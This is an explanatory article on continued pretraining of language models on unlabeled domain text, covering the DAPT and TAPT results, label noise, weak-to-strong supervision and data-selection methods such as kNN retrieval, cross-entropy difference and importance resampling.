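# Continued Pretraining on Unlabeled Domain Text Before Learning from Scarce or Noisy Labels

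## Three training stages, unlabeled text and weak labels

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, based on the surrounding text. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first phase of training on very large collections of general writing. Continued pretraining trains the model further on unlabeled text, with the same kind of text-prediction loss. Researchers often want to use such a model for something narrower, like judging the tone of a review, and they tend to have plenty of relevant text but few labeled examples. Continued pretraining lets the model learn from that text before it is trained on the labels.

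*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice in language-processing research since 2018 as training a model on a large unlabeled corpus, then fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its parameters on labeled examples of the task. Continued pretraining adds a stage between these two. The paper named two versions of it, domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which uses a large corpus from the task's broad domain, and task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT), which uses the task's own unlabeled inputs.

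### Twenty labeled reviews

For example, the IMDb dataset contains 50,000 movie reviews labeled positive or negative, half for training and half for testing, and another 50,000 with no label. Suppose a researcher has the labels of only 20 training reviews, ten positive and ten negative.

The first stage is already done when the researcher downloads a model such as BERT, which Google trained on all of Wikipedia and other text. In the second stage, the researcher continues training BERT on movie reviews, ignoring whether the reviewer liked the film. This text can include the 20 labeled reviews with their labels removed. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) did something similar, hiding the labels of the whole training set, revealing ten per class, and training on all the text. In the third stage, the researcher replaces the word-predicting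 output layer with a small two-output classifier and fine-tunes the network on the 20 labeled reviews.

In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) measured the error at each of these points as a baseline for their own method.

| Starting point for fine-tuning | Labels | Error on IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 20 | 43.27% |
| BERT-large | 20 | 11.72% |
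| BERT-large after further training on unlabeled in-domain text | 20 | 6.50% |
| BERT-large | 25,000 | 4.51% |

Guessing would give about 50 percent, so 20 labels on their own teach a network with random weights very little. General pretraining does most of the work. The middle stage then takes off another 5.2 points, nearly three quarters of the distance between BERT with 20 labels and BERT with 25,000. (The comparison flatters the middle stage a little, since the 25,000-label model did not go through it.)

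The gain varied widely between datasets. On Yelp reviews, again with two classes and 20 labels, error fell from 10.55 to 2.94 percent, but on Amazon reviews it fell only from 15.54 to 12.17 percent. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries by topic, the extra stage brought no improvement. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because DBpedia derives from Wikipedia, which was already in BERT's training text. These figures date from 2019, and BERT-large is small by present standards.

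### The two losses

A loss is the number that training pushes down. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, set out the two that matter for continued pretraining. For a text of $T$ tokens, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, the next-token loss, also known as the causal loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

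Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the actual next token given only the earlier tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. To reach a low loss on movie reviews, the model must therefore assign high probability to the words reviewers use.

The masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{M}}),$$

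where $\mathcal{M}$ is a random set of positions and $\mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the text with a placeholder at each of them. The model has the words on both sides of a gap and learns to fill it.

If $\mathcal{M}$ is {1, 3} in the five-word sentence "The script was painfully dull", the model sees "script", "painfully" and "dull" and must predict "The" and "was", which teaches it grammar. If $\mathcal{M}$ is {5}, it must predict "dull", and it helps to have learned how reviewers write about scripts they disliked. With the next-token loss, the model makes the same prediction at the last position. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which everything to the right is hidden.

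Neither loss includes a term for sentiment. Many of the predictions concern grammar, names and plot, so any improvement in telling praise from blame is a by-product. Salience is how easily a little supervision can draw a concept out of a model's internal representations, and the middle stage is meant to raise the salience of the right concept.

In their task-adaptive runs, Gururangan and colleagues masked each token with probability 0.15 and chose new positions on each of 100 passes over a task's text, which gets more training out of a small corpus. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried masking rates from 20 to 50 percent and found no single best one. They trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the models trained with masked prediction generally did better than those trained with next-token prediction, especially at question answering. The next-token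 models learned faster early on and were less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning. When extra training steps were available, adding masked training to a next-token model helped more than continuing to train a masked one. All the training text was general web text, so these results bear on the choice of loss but don't measure the value of domain text. The choice of loss usually follows from the model, since BERT and its relatives use masked prediction and the GPT models behind chat assistants use next-token prediction.

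### Where the middle stage came from

The middle stage is older than BERT. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, had no general stage in front of it. They took an LSTM, a type of network that processes text one word at a time, and trained it on unlabeled text, either to predict the next word or to take in a whole document and reproduce it. The resulting weights served as the starting point for a classifier. On IMDb, with all the labels available, error fell from 13.5 percent to 7.24 percent for the reproducing version. (For the next-word version their table has 7.64 and their text 8.98.)

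Dai and Le's result on Rotten Tomatoes, a smaller set of single-sentence reviews, comes closer to the later idea because the benefit came from a large amount of related text outside the task's own data. Pretraining on the dataset's own sentences hardly helped, and error stayed near 20 percent. Adding 7.9 million unlabeled Amazon movie reviews to the pretraining lowered the error to 16.7 percent.

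Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, put a general stage first and so arrived at the present three. Their method, ULMFiT, works as follows:

1. Train a next-word model (again an LSTM) on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. Continue the same training on text from the target task.
3. Add a classifier and train it on the labels, starting with the last layer alone and letting the lower layers change one at a time.

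Much of the paper concerns how to do this without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the network learned in earlier training. In the second stage, for instance, each layer's learning rate is that of the layer above it divided by 2.6, and the overall rate rises briefly and then falls for the rest of training. On TREC-6, a small set of questions to sort by type, adding a plain second stage raised the error slightly, from 6.38 percent to 6.54, while the full recipe lowered it to 5.69. On IMDb, the full recipe lowered the error from 6.99 percent to 5.00.

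With 100 labeled IMDb reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many labels when its second stage used only the text of those reviews, and one trained on 100 times as many when that stage also used 50,000 unlabeled reviews. On AG, a set of news articles, the two factors were 20 and 50. Training from scratch was a weak baseline even in 2018, so it is more informative to compare the two IMDb results with each other, since they differ mainly in the amount of unlabeled text. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reran the published code and got somewhat higher error rates than the original.

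### Few labels and wrong labels

All these experiments treated the labels as correct, however few there were. Wrong labels are a different problem, and the kind of error matters.

Twenty correct labels are too few because too many rules fit them. If reviews have 10,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to their verdicts, and each feature has a 50% chance of matching any given label, about 60 of them will match at least 16 of the 20 labels by luck. More labels solve this problem. Starting from a model in which the relevant feature already stands out may solve it too, which is the simplest argument for the middle stage.

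Now suppose there are thousands of labels, each flipped at random with the same probability $\rho < 1/2$, regardless of the review. Each label is still correct with probability $1-\rho > 1/2$, so a model that learns the more likely label for each kind of review learns the correct label. Random errors make each label less informative, but having more labels compensates for this.

A rater who takes every sarcastic review at face value causes a worse problem. This rater mislabels most of them, so a model that fits the labels perfectly learns the same mistake, and adding more labels from the same rater reinforces it.

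Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this contrast in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, holding label accuracy equal. They extracted a model's internal activations on a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervising classifiers used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor's errors exactly. When trained on a supervisor's labels, it ended up little better than that supervisor. When trained on equally accurate labels made by flipping true ones at random, it did far better than the labels it had learned from. In a third version, they added random flips to one such supervisor's labels, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy. It had averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so label accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a model will learn.

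The middle stage's effect on systematic errors is less obvious than its effect on scarcity. The unlabeled reviews don't indicate whose reading of sarcasm is correct. Training on them might make true sentiment easier to learn than the rater's shortcut, but it might also make the shortcut easier to learn.

### Reward models and weak supervisors

Preference data gives systematic errors an easy way in. A reward model scores the responses of an AI assistant, and it learns from preference comparisons: a labeler looks at a dialog $d$ and two candidate responses, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and marks the better one. The model $M$ gives each response a single number, and the difference between the two numbers yields a prediction,

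$$P(c_2 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(M(d, c_2) - M(d, c_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With scores of 0.2 and 1.2, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that the labeler prefers the second response. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the labelers' choices as well as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The labels record what labelers preferred, so if labelers lean toward long or confident answers, the reward model learns that preference along with whatever it learns about quality, and the assistant's training rewards both.

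Burns and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the labeler is worse at the task than the model in training, as people may be when they come to judge systems more capable than themselves. They put a small model in the person's place. First they train the small model on true labels from half of the data; this is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on the other half become the weak labels. A larger model that they fine-tune on the weak labels is the strong student, and the same larger model fine-tuned on true labels is the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) locates the student between the other two:

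$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the weak supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student is right 66 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, PGR is $(66-60)/(80-60) = 6/20$, or 30 percent. A student that copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. In the 2023 experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language benchmarks. On the reward-modeling data behind ChatGPT, plain fine-tuning on weak labels usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

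Continued pretraining can change the ceiling as well as the student's accuracy, so PGR can fall even when the student improves. Suppose it raises the ceiling in the example from 80 to 86 and the student from 66 to 67. PGR then drops from 30 to 27 percent. The accuracies therefore need to be reported alongside PGR.

The formula also depends on the ceiling's labels being correct, which is doubtful for preferences. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 30 percent of a set of human preferences, on questions about subjects such as baking and philosophy, then used it to label the rest for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Another preference model scored the results against a common baseline. Strong models trained on the weak model's labels averaged 55.8 percent, above the supposed ceiling of 53.9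 percent for those trained on human labels. The weak model may have smoothed out noise in the human choices, or it may share biases with the model that did the scoring; the averages are consistent with either explanation.

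## What domain-adaptive and task-adaptive pretraining do and how much they gain

The IMDb example treated all movie reviews as one pool of unlabeled text. Gururangan and colleagues separated the broad domain from the task's own inputs and measured what each adds on eight classification tasks. They started from RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT that also learns by filling gaps in text. It was trained on far more data than BERT, over 160 gigabytes of encyclopedia articles, books, news and web pages. Earlier studies had shown that continued pretraining helped models trained on narrower text, so it was unclear whether it would help a model trained this broadly.

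### The two procedures

For DAPT, they gathered a corpus for each of four domains: 2.68 million biomedical papers, 2.22 million computer science papers, 11.9 million news articles and 24.75 million Amazon reviews. They then continued RoBERTa's masked training on each corpus separately for 12,500 steps. Each step updates the parameters once using 2,048 sequences of text, so each run covered about 25.6 million sequences, or roughly one pass through the corpus. The run on reviews covered only 2.1 billion tokens because reviews are short, while the others covered 6.7 to 8.1 billion. The result was four adapted models, each usable for any task in its domain.

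TAPT applies the same loss to the task's own inputs, which can be very few. The smallest training set had 515 news articles. Training makes 100 passes over the text with new random masks each time, which partly makes up for the small amount of data. Three tokens can be masked in a 20-token sentence in 1,140 ways, so the model rarely sees the same masked version twice. "Don't Stop Pretraining" also tests the two procedures in sequence, with DAPT first, on the suspicion that the opposite order would make the model forget the task's text.

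The researchers then fine-tuned every version on the task's labels in the same way, using five random seeds, and averaged the results. A seed fixes random choices such as the classifier's starting weights. They trained only one DAPT model per domain, so the spread across seeds doesn't include variation between DAPT runs.

### Results on eight tasks

| Domain | Task | Training labels | Test items | RoBERTa | DAPT | TAPT | DAPT, then TAPT |
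|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | ChemProt: how a chemical and a protein relate | 4,169 | 3,469 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Biomedical | RCT: role of a sentence in an abstract | 18,040 | 30,135 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Computer science | ACL-ARC: purpose of a citation | 1,688 | 139 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Computer science | SciERC: how two scientific terms relate | 3,219 | 974 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
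| News | Hyperpartisan: whether an article is extremely partisan | 515 | 65 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News | AG News: topic | 115,000 | 7,600 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Reviews | Helpfulness: whether a review is helpful | 115,251 | 25,000 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Reviews | IMDb: praise or blame | 20,000 | 25,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

The scores are F1, which combines how often the model is right when it picks a class with the share of that class's true members it finds. For ChemProt and RCT, the score pools all the items. For the other tasks, it is the unweighted average of the class scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

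DAPT improved seven of the eight tasks and did not change the score on AG News. TAPT improved all eight, and it beat DAPT on every news and review task as well as on RCT. Running both gave the highest score on every task except Hyperpartisan, where TAPT alone scored 0.4 points higher.

### Label count and distance from the pretraining text

With both stages, the four tasks with fewer than 5,000 labels gained 5.6 points on average and the four with more labels gained 1.4. Part of this difference arises because the tasks with more labels started closer to a perfect score. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the average gain was about 23 percent for the tasks with fewer labels and 10 percent for the others, a ratio of a little over two instead of four.

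Tasks differ in many ways besides their label counts, so removing labels from one task is a better test than comparing different tasks. The researchers did this with RCT, keeping 500 labeled examples. DAPT improved the score by 0.4 points with all the labels and by 3.2 points with 500 (from 79.3 to 82.5), which supports the idea that DAPT matters more when labels are scarce.

TAPT's gain stayed at 0.5 points. By itself, TAPT trains only on the text of the labeled examples, so using fewer labeled examples also shrank its corpus to 80 kilobytes. A task with few labels therefore gains little from TAPT unless more unlabeled text of the same kind is available.

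Gururangan and colleagues also expected the gain from DAPT to grow with the distance between the domain and RoBERTa's original training text. They estimated this distance from vocabulary. For each domain, they sampled documents and listed the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out stopwords such as "the" and "of". The overlap between domains $A$ and $B$ is the share of the two lists that matches:

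$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|V_A\cap V_B|}{10{,}000}.$$

Reviews and news, for example, share 40 percent, or 4,000 words. Both overlap strongly with RoBERTa's pretraining text, while biomedical and computer science papers overlap much less. The measured overlap between news and RoBERTa's text is probably too high. RoBERTa's original corpus was not public, so the researchers built a substitute from similar sources, including RealNews, which they also used as their news domain.

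DAPT's gains loosely follow this ordering. The two computer science tasks gained 12.4 and 3.5 points, and no news or review task gained more than 1.6. But three of the four tasks in distant domains also had few labels, compared with one of the four in near domains, so the effects of distance and label count are hard to separate. Distance made no visible difference among the tasks with many labels. DAPT added 0.4 points on both RCT, which is in a distant domain, and IMDb, which is in a near one.

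Other measures of distance give mixed results. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) examines a related choice, whether to mix specialized text into pretraining from the start. In a controlled test that varied the amount of Japanese text, five standard similarity measures all tracked the benefit closely. For music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, the same measures disagreed about which domain was closest to the general corpus. The only measure that ranked the three benefits correctly was the loss an ordinarily pretrained model still had on each domain after fine-tuning, though a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

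### What the language-modeling loss reveals

To check whether DAPT improved the model's predictions of domain text, Gururangan and colleagues measured its masked loss on 50,000 held-out documents per domain, before and after.

| Domain | Loss before DAPT | Loss after DAPT | F1 gain from DAPT on the domain's two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 1.32 | 0.99 | 2.3 and 0.4 |
| Computer science | 1.63 | 1.34 | 12.4 and 3.5 |
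| News | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.6 and 0.0 |
| Reviews | 2.10 | 1.93 | 1.4 and 0.4 |

A loss of $L$ means the model typically gives the hidden token a probability of $e^{-L}$. On biomedical papers, this probability rose from about 27 to 37 percent, the largest improvement of the four domains, yet the biomedical tasks gained less than the computer science ones. On news, the probability fell from about 34 to 31 percent. RoBERTa had already trained on a lot of news, so it had little left to learn from more, and restarting at a high learning rate may have disrupted what it had learned.

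RoBERTa's loss before DAPT is also a poor measure of how far a domain is from its pretraining text. The loss was highest on reviews, even though their vocabulary is close to that of the pretraining text. Reviews are much shorter than the other documents, so the model has less context for predicting each masked token.

Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, found a starker mismatch between pretraining loss and classifier accuracy in GPT-2, an early next-token model. A second pass over a small sample of task text lowered the pretraining loss by 20 percent on average, but the resulting classifiers were less accurate than those with no extra pretraining, because the model had overfitted the sample. RoBERTa benefited from 100 passes, which may be because its masks are redrawn each time, whereas GPT-2's loss uses no masks. A falling loss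 on the training text is therefore weak evidence that the extra pretraining is working, and comparing fine-tuned classifiers on held-out labels is safer.

### How precise the gains are

ACL-ARC has the largest gain in the table and one of the smallest test sets, with 139 items. One item changes accuracy by 0.7 points there and by 1.5 points on Hyperpartisan, which has 65 items. One item can change ACL-ARC's F1 score by more, because that score is an average over six classes. If a class has five test items and the model never assigns other items to it, finding four of the five instead of three raises the overall score by 2.3 points.

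For a model that is right about 75 percent of the time, the standard error of accuracy on 139 items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{139}}\approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 points. On Hyperpartisan it is about 4 points and on AG News about 0.3. Averaging over five seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, since every seed faces the same test items. All the models face the same items too, so the difference between two of them can be more precise than either score, but with so few items it is still rough.

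Results on the development sets, which are separate labeled samples for checking a model during training, differ sharply from the test results. On ACL-ARC's 114 development items, DAPT gained 1.9 points, compared with 12.4 on the test set. On Hyperpartisan's 65 development items, plain RoBERTa scored 84.0 and every adapted version did worse, with DAPT at 79.1, although every adapted version had beaten plain RoBERTa on the test set. Gururangan and colleagues also discarded the Hyperpartisan seeds on which fine-tuning failed and drew new ones, so the reported spread understates how unstable the task is. The Hyperpartisan results are very weak evidence for or against adaptation. On ACL-ARC, the 12.4 points probably reflect a real but smaller gain, increased by chance.

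SciERC and ChemProt are better evidence of what DAPT does with a few thousand labels. DAPT raised the SciERC score by 3.5 points on the test set and 4.6 on the development set, and the ChemProt score by 2.3 on the test set and 0.9 on the development set. The small gains on AG News and IMDb are also believable, because their test sets are large and their scores barely changed between seeds.

### What each procedure costs

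On the version of RCT with 500 labels, TAPT took about 200 steps and DAPT took 12,500. Gururangan and colleagues put TAPT at nearly 60 times faster on the same hardware, which is close to the ratio of steps. TAPT's steps were smaller, so the difference in the amount of text is greater still: 100 passes over 500 examples make 50,000 sequences, about one five-hundredth of DAPT's 25.6 million. DAPT also needed 47 gigabytes of storage for its text, nearly 600,000 times as much as TAPT. (They give a ratio of 5.8 million, which doesn't match their own figures.)

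TAPT's compute advantage over DAPT shrinks as the task's dataset grows. On AG News, 100 passes over 115,000 articles come to 11.5 million sequences, almost half as many as in a DAPT run. But DAPT only has to be run once per domain, because the adapted model can be reused for many tasks.

For a single small task, TAPT took less compute than DAPT but also gave a smaller gain. With 500 RCT labels, TAPT added 0.5 points, DAPT added 3.2 and the two together added 3.7. A researcher who can find a model that someone else has already adapted to the domain mostly avoids this trade-off and can run TAPT on that model with little extra compute.

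### Later studies

RoBERTa is now an old model, but later work also finds a modest average gain, though not for every model and task. Dubey ran the closest test with scarce labels, using BERT and GPT-2 on 25 classification tasks. Each trial drew 50 or 100 labeled examples and a separate sample of 50 to 500 unlabeled texts from the same task. Continued pretraining on the unlabeled texts raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the setting. Accuracy fell overall on only two tasks, by less than a point each.

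In Dubey's results, BERT gained 3.5 to 4.1 points with 50 labels and 4.1 to 6.2 points with 100, while GPT-2's gains showed no clear trend. The gain therefore did not rise steadily as labels became scarcer, perhaps because a classifier trained on 50 examples is too erratic to make full use of a better starting point. Using more unlabeled text, up to the limit of 500, made no consistent difference.

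Dubey repeated each trial 20 to 100 times with new samples, because results from a handful of labels depend heavily on which ones are drawn. Dubey mainly tested whether pretraining on the test set's own text inflates scores, and found no consistent effect across all the trials. When Dubey kept only one sample per task, as most benchmarks do, about 47 percent of these reduced experiments showed an apparent effect. Gururangan and colleagues had only one labeled sample per task, so their five seeds don't capture the variation between samples.

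DAPT can still help newer models that were pretrained on far more text than BERT. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested this with ModernBERT, a recent BERT-style model trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly 500 times as many as BERT. Further training on 8.3 million US court opinions raised F1 from 65.3 to 67.5 at sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject, and from 74.8 to 76.1 at picking the correct holding of a case. The larger ModernBERT gained 0.7 and 1.7 points on the same tasks, though the 0.7 was within the noise. These gains are about as large as those of the first legal models built on BERT.

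On the Supreme Court task, DAPT helped more when the model saw less of each opinion. With a limit of 512 tokens, DAPT raised the smaller model's score by 4.7 points and the larger model's by 4.0. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the gains were 2.2 and 0.7 points. Domain knowledge seems to make up for some of the missing text.

The results for software engineering are less favorable. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) continued the pretraining of 16 models on 3.3 billion tokens of bug reports, forum posts and paper abstracts, with the code removed. They then fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks, such as deciding whether an issue reports a bug. The average gain was 1.9 points, and a statistical comparison across tasks was inconclusive for nearly all the models. RoBERTa-base, the model that Gururangan and colleagues used, also gained 1.9 points. The larger ModernBERT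 lost 3.4 points.

RoBERTa-large gained the most from DAPT, 9.4 points, but it had started 14 points below the smaller RoBERTa model. A larger model would not normally do so much worse, so some of its fine-tuning runs had probably failed. DAPT may therefore have made fine-tuning more stable as well as teaching the model about software. Peña and Herbold used a single seed, so they couldn't separate these two effects.

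Results on climate text are similar. In *Climate-ModernBERT*, Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) adapted ModernBERT to several mixtures of climate text and tested it on nine tasks. Average F1 rose from 73.5 to between 74.1 and 74.7, with a typical spread between seeds of more than a point. Averaging the weights of three separately adapted models raised it to 76.3. The score for identifying net-zero targets, already 98.7 with the original model, hardly changed, much like AG News in 2020. Retrieval of relevant passages got worse with every mixture, slightly with some and substantially with others. The original model had skipped the final phase of its training, in which the learning rate falls, while the adapted models went through such a phase on climate text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the falling learning rate instead of the climate text.

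These three 2026 studies show that DAPT can still help recent BERT-style models, usually by a point or two. None of them varied the number of labels within a task, so the evidence that DAPT helps more when labels are scarce still comes mainly from the 2020 experiment with RCT.

These results more strongly support keeping the general stage. Stammbach and Henderson also trained a legal model from random weights on the same court opinions, and it scored 63.4 on the Supreme Court task, below the unadapted ModernBERT. Peña and Herbold's models trained from scratch scored 9.4 points lower than the originals on average, though two drops of about 40 points account for most of that gap. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025), training on a small specialized corpus alone was often about as good as general pretraining, and using both gave the largest improvements.

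Results for TAPT are more mixed. In *Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training for Arabic Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2025), TAPT made models worse at judging sentiment toward a particular feature of a product or service, possibly because the task's text was limited or its classes were unbalanced. It made most of them better at finding the words that name the feature. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports that TAPT improved on the original model and roughly matched DAPT for social media posts in African languages. But its unlabeled text came from the datasets of related tasks, such as hate speech for a sentiment task, so the procedure was closer to DAPT on a very small corpus.

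## Choosing the unlabeled text

TAPT had only 500 labeled sentences from RCT to train on, while DAPT used 25 million documents that were only loosely related to the task. Selection methods are used to build a training set between these extremes. Given a small sample of task text, $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$, and a much larger pool, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, they select the part of the pool most worth training on, within a budget usually counted in tokens or documents.

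The most suitable text often already exists, because people who build datasets tend to collect more text than they can afford to label. Gururangan and colleagues call training on this larger collection Curated-TAPT. On RCT, they kept 500 labels and used the other 180,000 or so training sentences as unlabeled text. (Their table of tasks gives RCT only 18,040 training sentences, which looks like a misprint.) Curated-TAPT scored 83.4, compared with 79.8 for TAPT and 82.5 for DAPT, and used less than a hundredth as many documents as DAPT. When no such collection is available, researchers try to get close to this result by selecting text automatically.

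### Retrieving neighbors of the task text

The automatic method in "Don't Stop Pretraining" is kNN-TAPT, short for k-nearest-neighbors TAPT. It works as follows:

1. Train VAMPIRE, a light model that ignores word order, on a million sentences from the domain.
2. Use VAMPIRE to turn each task sentence and each domain sentence into a vector.
3. For each task sentence, retrieve the $k$ domain sentences whose vectors point in the most similar direction.
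4. Continue RoBERTa's masked training on the task sentences and the retrieved sentences together.

As a control, the researchers also added 50 randomly chosen domain sentences per task sentence.

| Text for continued pretraining | ChemProt | ACL-ARC | RCT, 500 labels | Steps (RCT) | Documents (RCT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 63.0 | 79.3 | – | – |
| Task text (TAPT) | 82.6 | 67.4 | 79.8 | 200 | 500 |
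| Task text and random additions | 81.9 | 69.7 | 80.6 | – | – |
| Task text and neighbors, $k=50$ | 83.3 | 70.7 | 80.8 | 1,100 | 24,000 |
| Task text and neighbors, $k=150$ | 83.2 | 73.3 | 81.2 | 3,200 | 66,000 |
| Task text and neighbors, $k=500$ | 83.3 | 75.5 | 81.7 | 9,000 | 185,000 |
| Curated task text | – | – | 83.4 | 8,800 | 180,000 |
| Domain corpus (DAPT) | 84.2 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 12,500 | 25 million |

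At $k=50$, adding random sentences gave most of the improvement over TAPT that adding neighbors did on two of the tasks (0.8 of the 1.0 points on RCT and 2.3 of the 3.3 on ACL-ARC). The choice of sentences clearly mattered only on ChemProt, where random additions erased TAPT's gain and neighbors doubled it.

Scores on RCT and ACL-ARC kept rising with $k$, but there was no random control at $k=150$ or $k=500$, so the rise may come from having more text rather than better text. ACL-ARC has 1,688 training examples, so $k=500$ means 844,000 retrievals from a pool of a million sentences. Even with many repeats, those retrievals could cover much of the pool, which would make it unsurprising that the score matches DAPT's.

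The comparison is cleaner on RCT, where curated text and 500 neighbors involve almost the same number of documents and steps. Curated text scored 1.7 points higher. RCT tests the role a sentence plays in an abstract, and the model used to find neighbors ignores word order, so it may be better at matching sentences by topic than by role.

Zhukova, Matt and Gipp (2025), in *Efficient Domain-adaptive Continual Pretraining for the Process Industry in the German Language*, adapted the method to short logs from chemical and pharmaceutical plants. For each log, they retrieved up to three neighbors from public technical text and up to three from other plant logs, then joined each group to the log so that its codes and abbreviations appeared next to related text. On a search test with 205 queries, the best of five configurations scored 35.3 after 4.5 GPU hours, compared with 27.4 for DAPT after 22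 hours and 33.9 for a long TAPT run after 6. Curated text did worse than TAPT here, but they made only one pass over it and at least 20 over the TAPT text.

Searching separately for each task example also worked well in pretraining from scratch. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Models with 7 billion parameters averaged 62.2 percent on ten benchmarks when the ranking favored documents very close to any one example, and 58.2 percent when it favored documents fairly close to many. The best share of the document pool to keep rose from 3 percent to 30 percent as compute increased a thousandfold.

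### Cross-entropy difference

A sentence can resemble the task text simply because it resembles most text. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, correct for this by comparing two language models, one trained on in-domain text $I$ and the other on a random sample of the pool $N$. Each model gives a sentence $s$ a cross-entropy, which is the next-token loss averaged over its words and measured in bits. The score is the difference,

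$$H_I(s) - H_N(s),$$

and the method keeps sentences that score below a threshold.

For example, suppose the task text is about chemicals and proteins. Both models give the words of "The results were significant" a typical probability of 1/64, or 6 bits per word, so the sentence's score is $6-6=0$. For "Aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenase", the typical probability is 1/256 (8 bits) under the in-domain model and 1/4,096 (12 bits) under the pool model, so the score is $8-12=-4$. The aspirin sentence ranks higher because it has the lower score, which reflects that it is much more likely in the task text than in the pool. If we used only the in-domain model, the first sentence would rank higher, because 6 is less than 8.

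Bayes' rule supports this choice. If part of the pool follows the same distribution as the in-domain text, the probability that a sentence belongs to that part is proportional to $P(s\mid I)/P(s\mid N)$. The score is the negative logarithm of this ratio, divided by the sentence's length. Without that division, the log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length in a sample of 1,000 sentences, so choosing by it picked mostly very short sentences and worked no better than choosing at random.

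Moore and Lewis used proceedings of the European Parliament as in-domain text and 3.4 billion tokens of news as the pool. They compared models by their perplexity on held-out proceedings, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. Training on all the news gave a perplexity of 135. The best subset chosen by the in-domain model alone contained 36 percent of the news and gave 124, while the best subset chosen by the difference contained less than 7 percent and gave 101. These were simple models based on counts of short word sequences, and the experiment measured only how well they predicted text, not their performance on a task.

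### Importance resampling

Keeping only the best-scoring sentences can fill the budget with the most typical ones. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, draw texts at random instead, with odds that make the selection resemble the task sample as a whole. Their method, DSIR, breaks each text into words and pairs of adjacent words and assigns each of these to one of 10,000 numbered buckets. The vector $z$ records how many fall into each bucket. Counting over the task sample gives bucket frequencies $\gamma_p$, counting over the pool gives $\gamma_q$, and each text receives the weight

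$$w = \frac{\prod_j \gamma_p[j]^{z[j]}}{\prod_j \gamma_q[j]^{z[j]}}.$$

DSIR then draws texts without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights.

Suppose there are only three buckets, with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the task sample and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 in the pool.

| Text | Counts $z$ | Weight $w$ | Chance of being drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.075 / 0.0156 = 4.8 | 81% |
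| B | 1, 1, 1 | 0.030 / 0.0313 = 0.96 | 16% |
| C | 0, 1, 2 | 0.012 / 0.0625 = 0.19 | 3% |

If only one text can be chosen, strict ranking always picks A, whereas resampling picks B or C about one time in five. Real texts contain hundreds of words and word pairs, so their weights differ far more and resampling should behave more like ranking.

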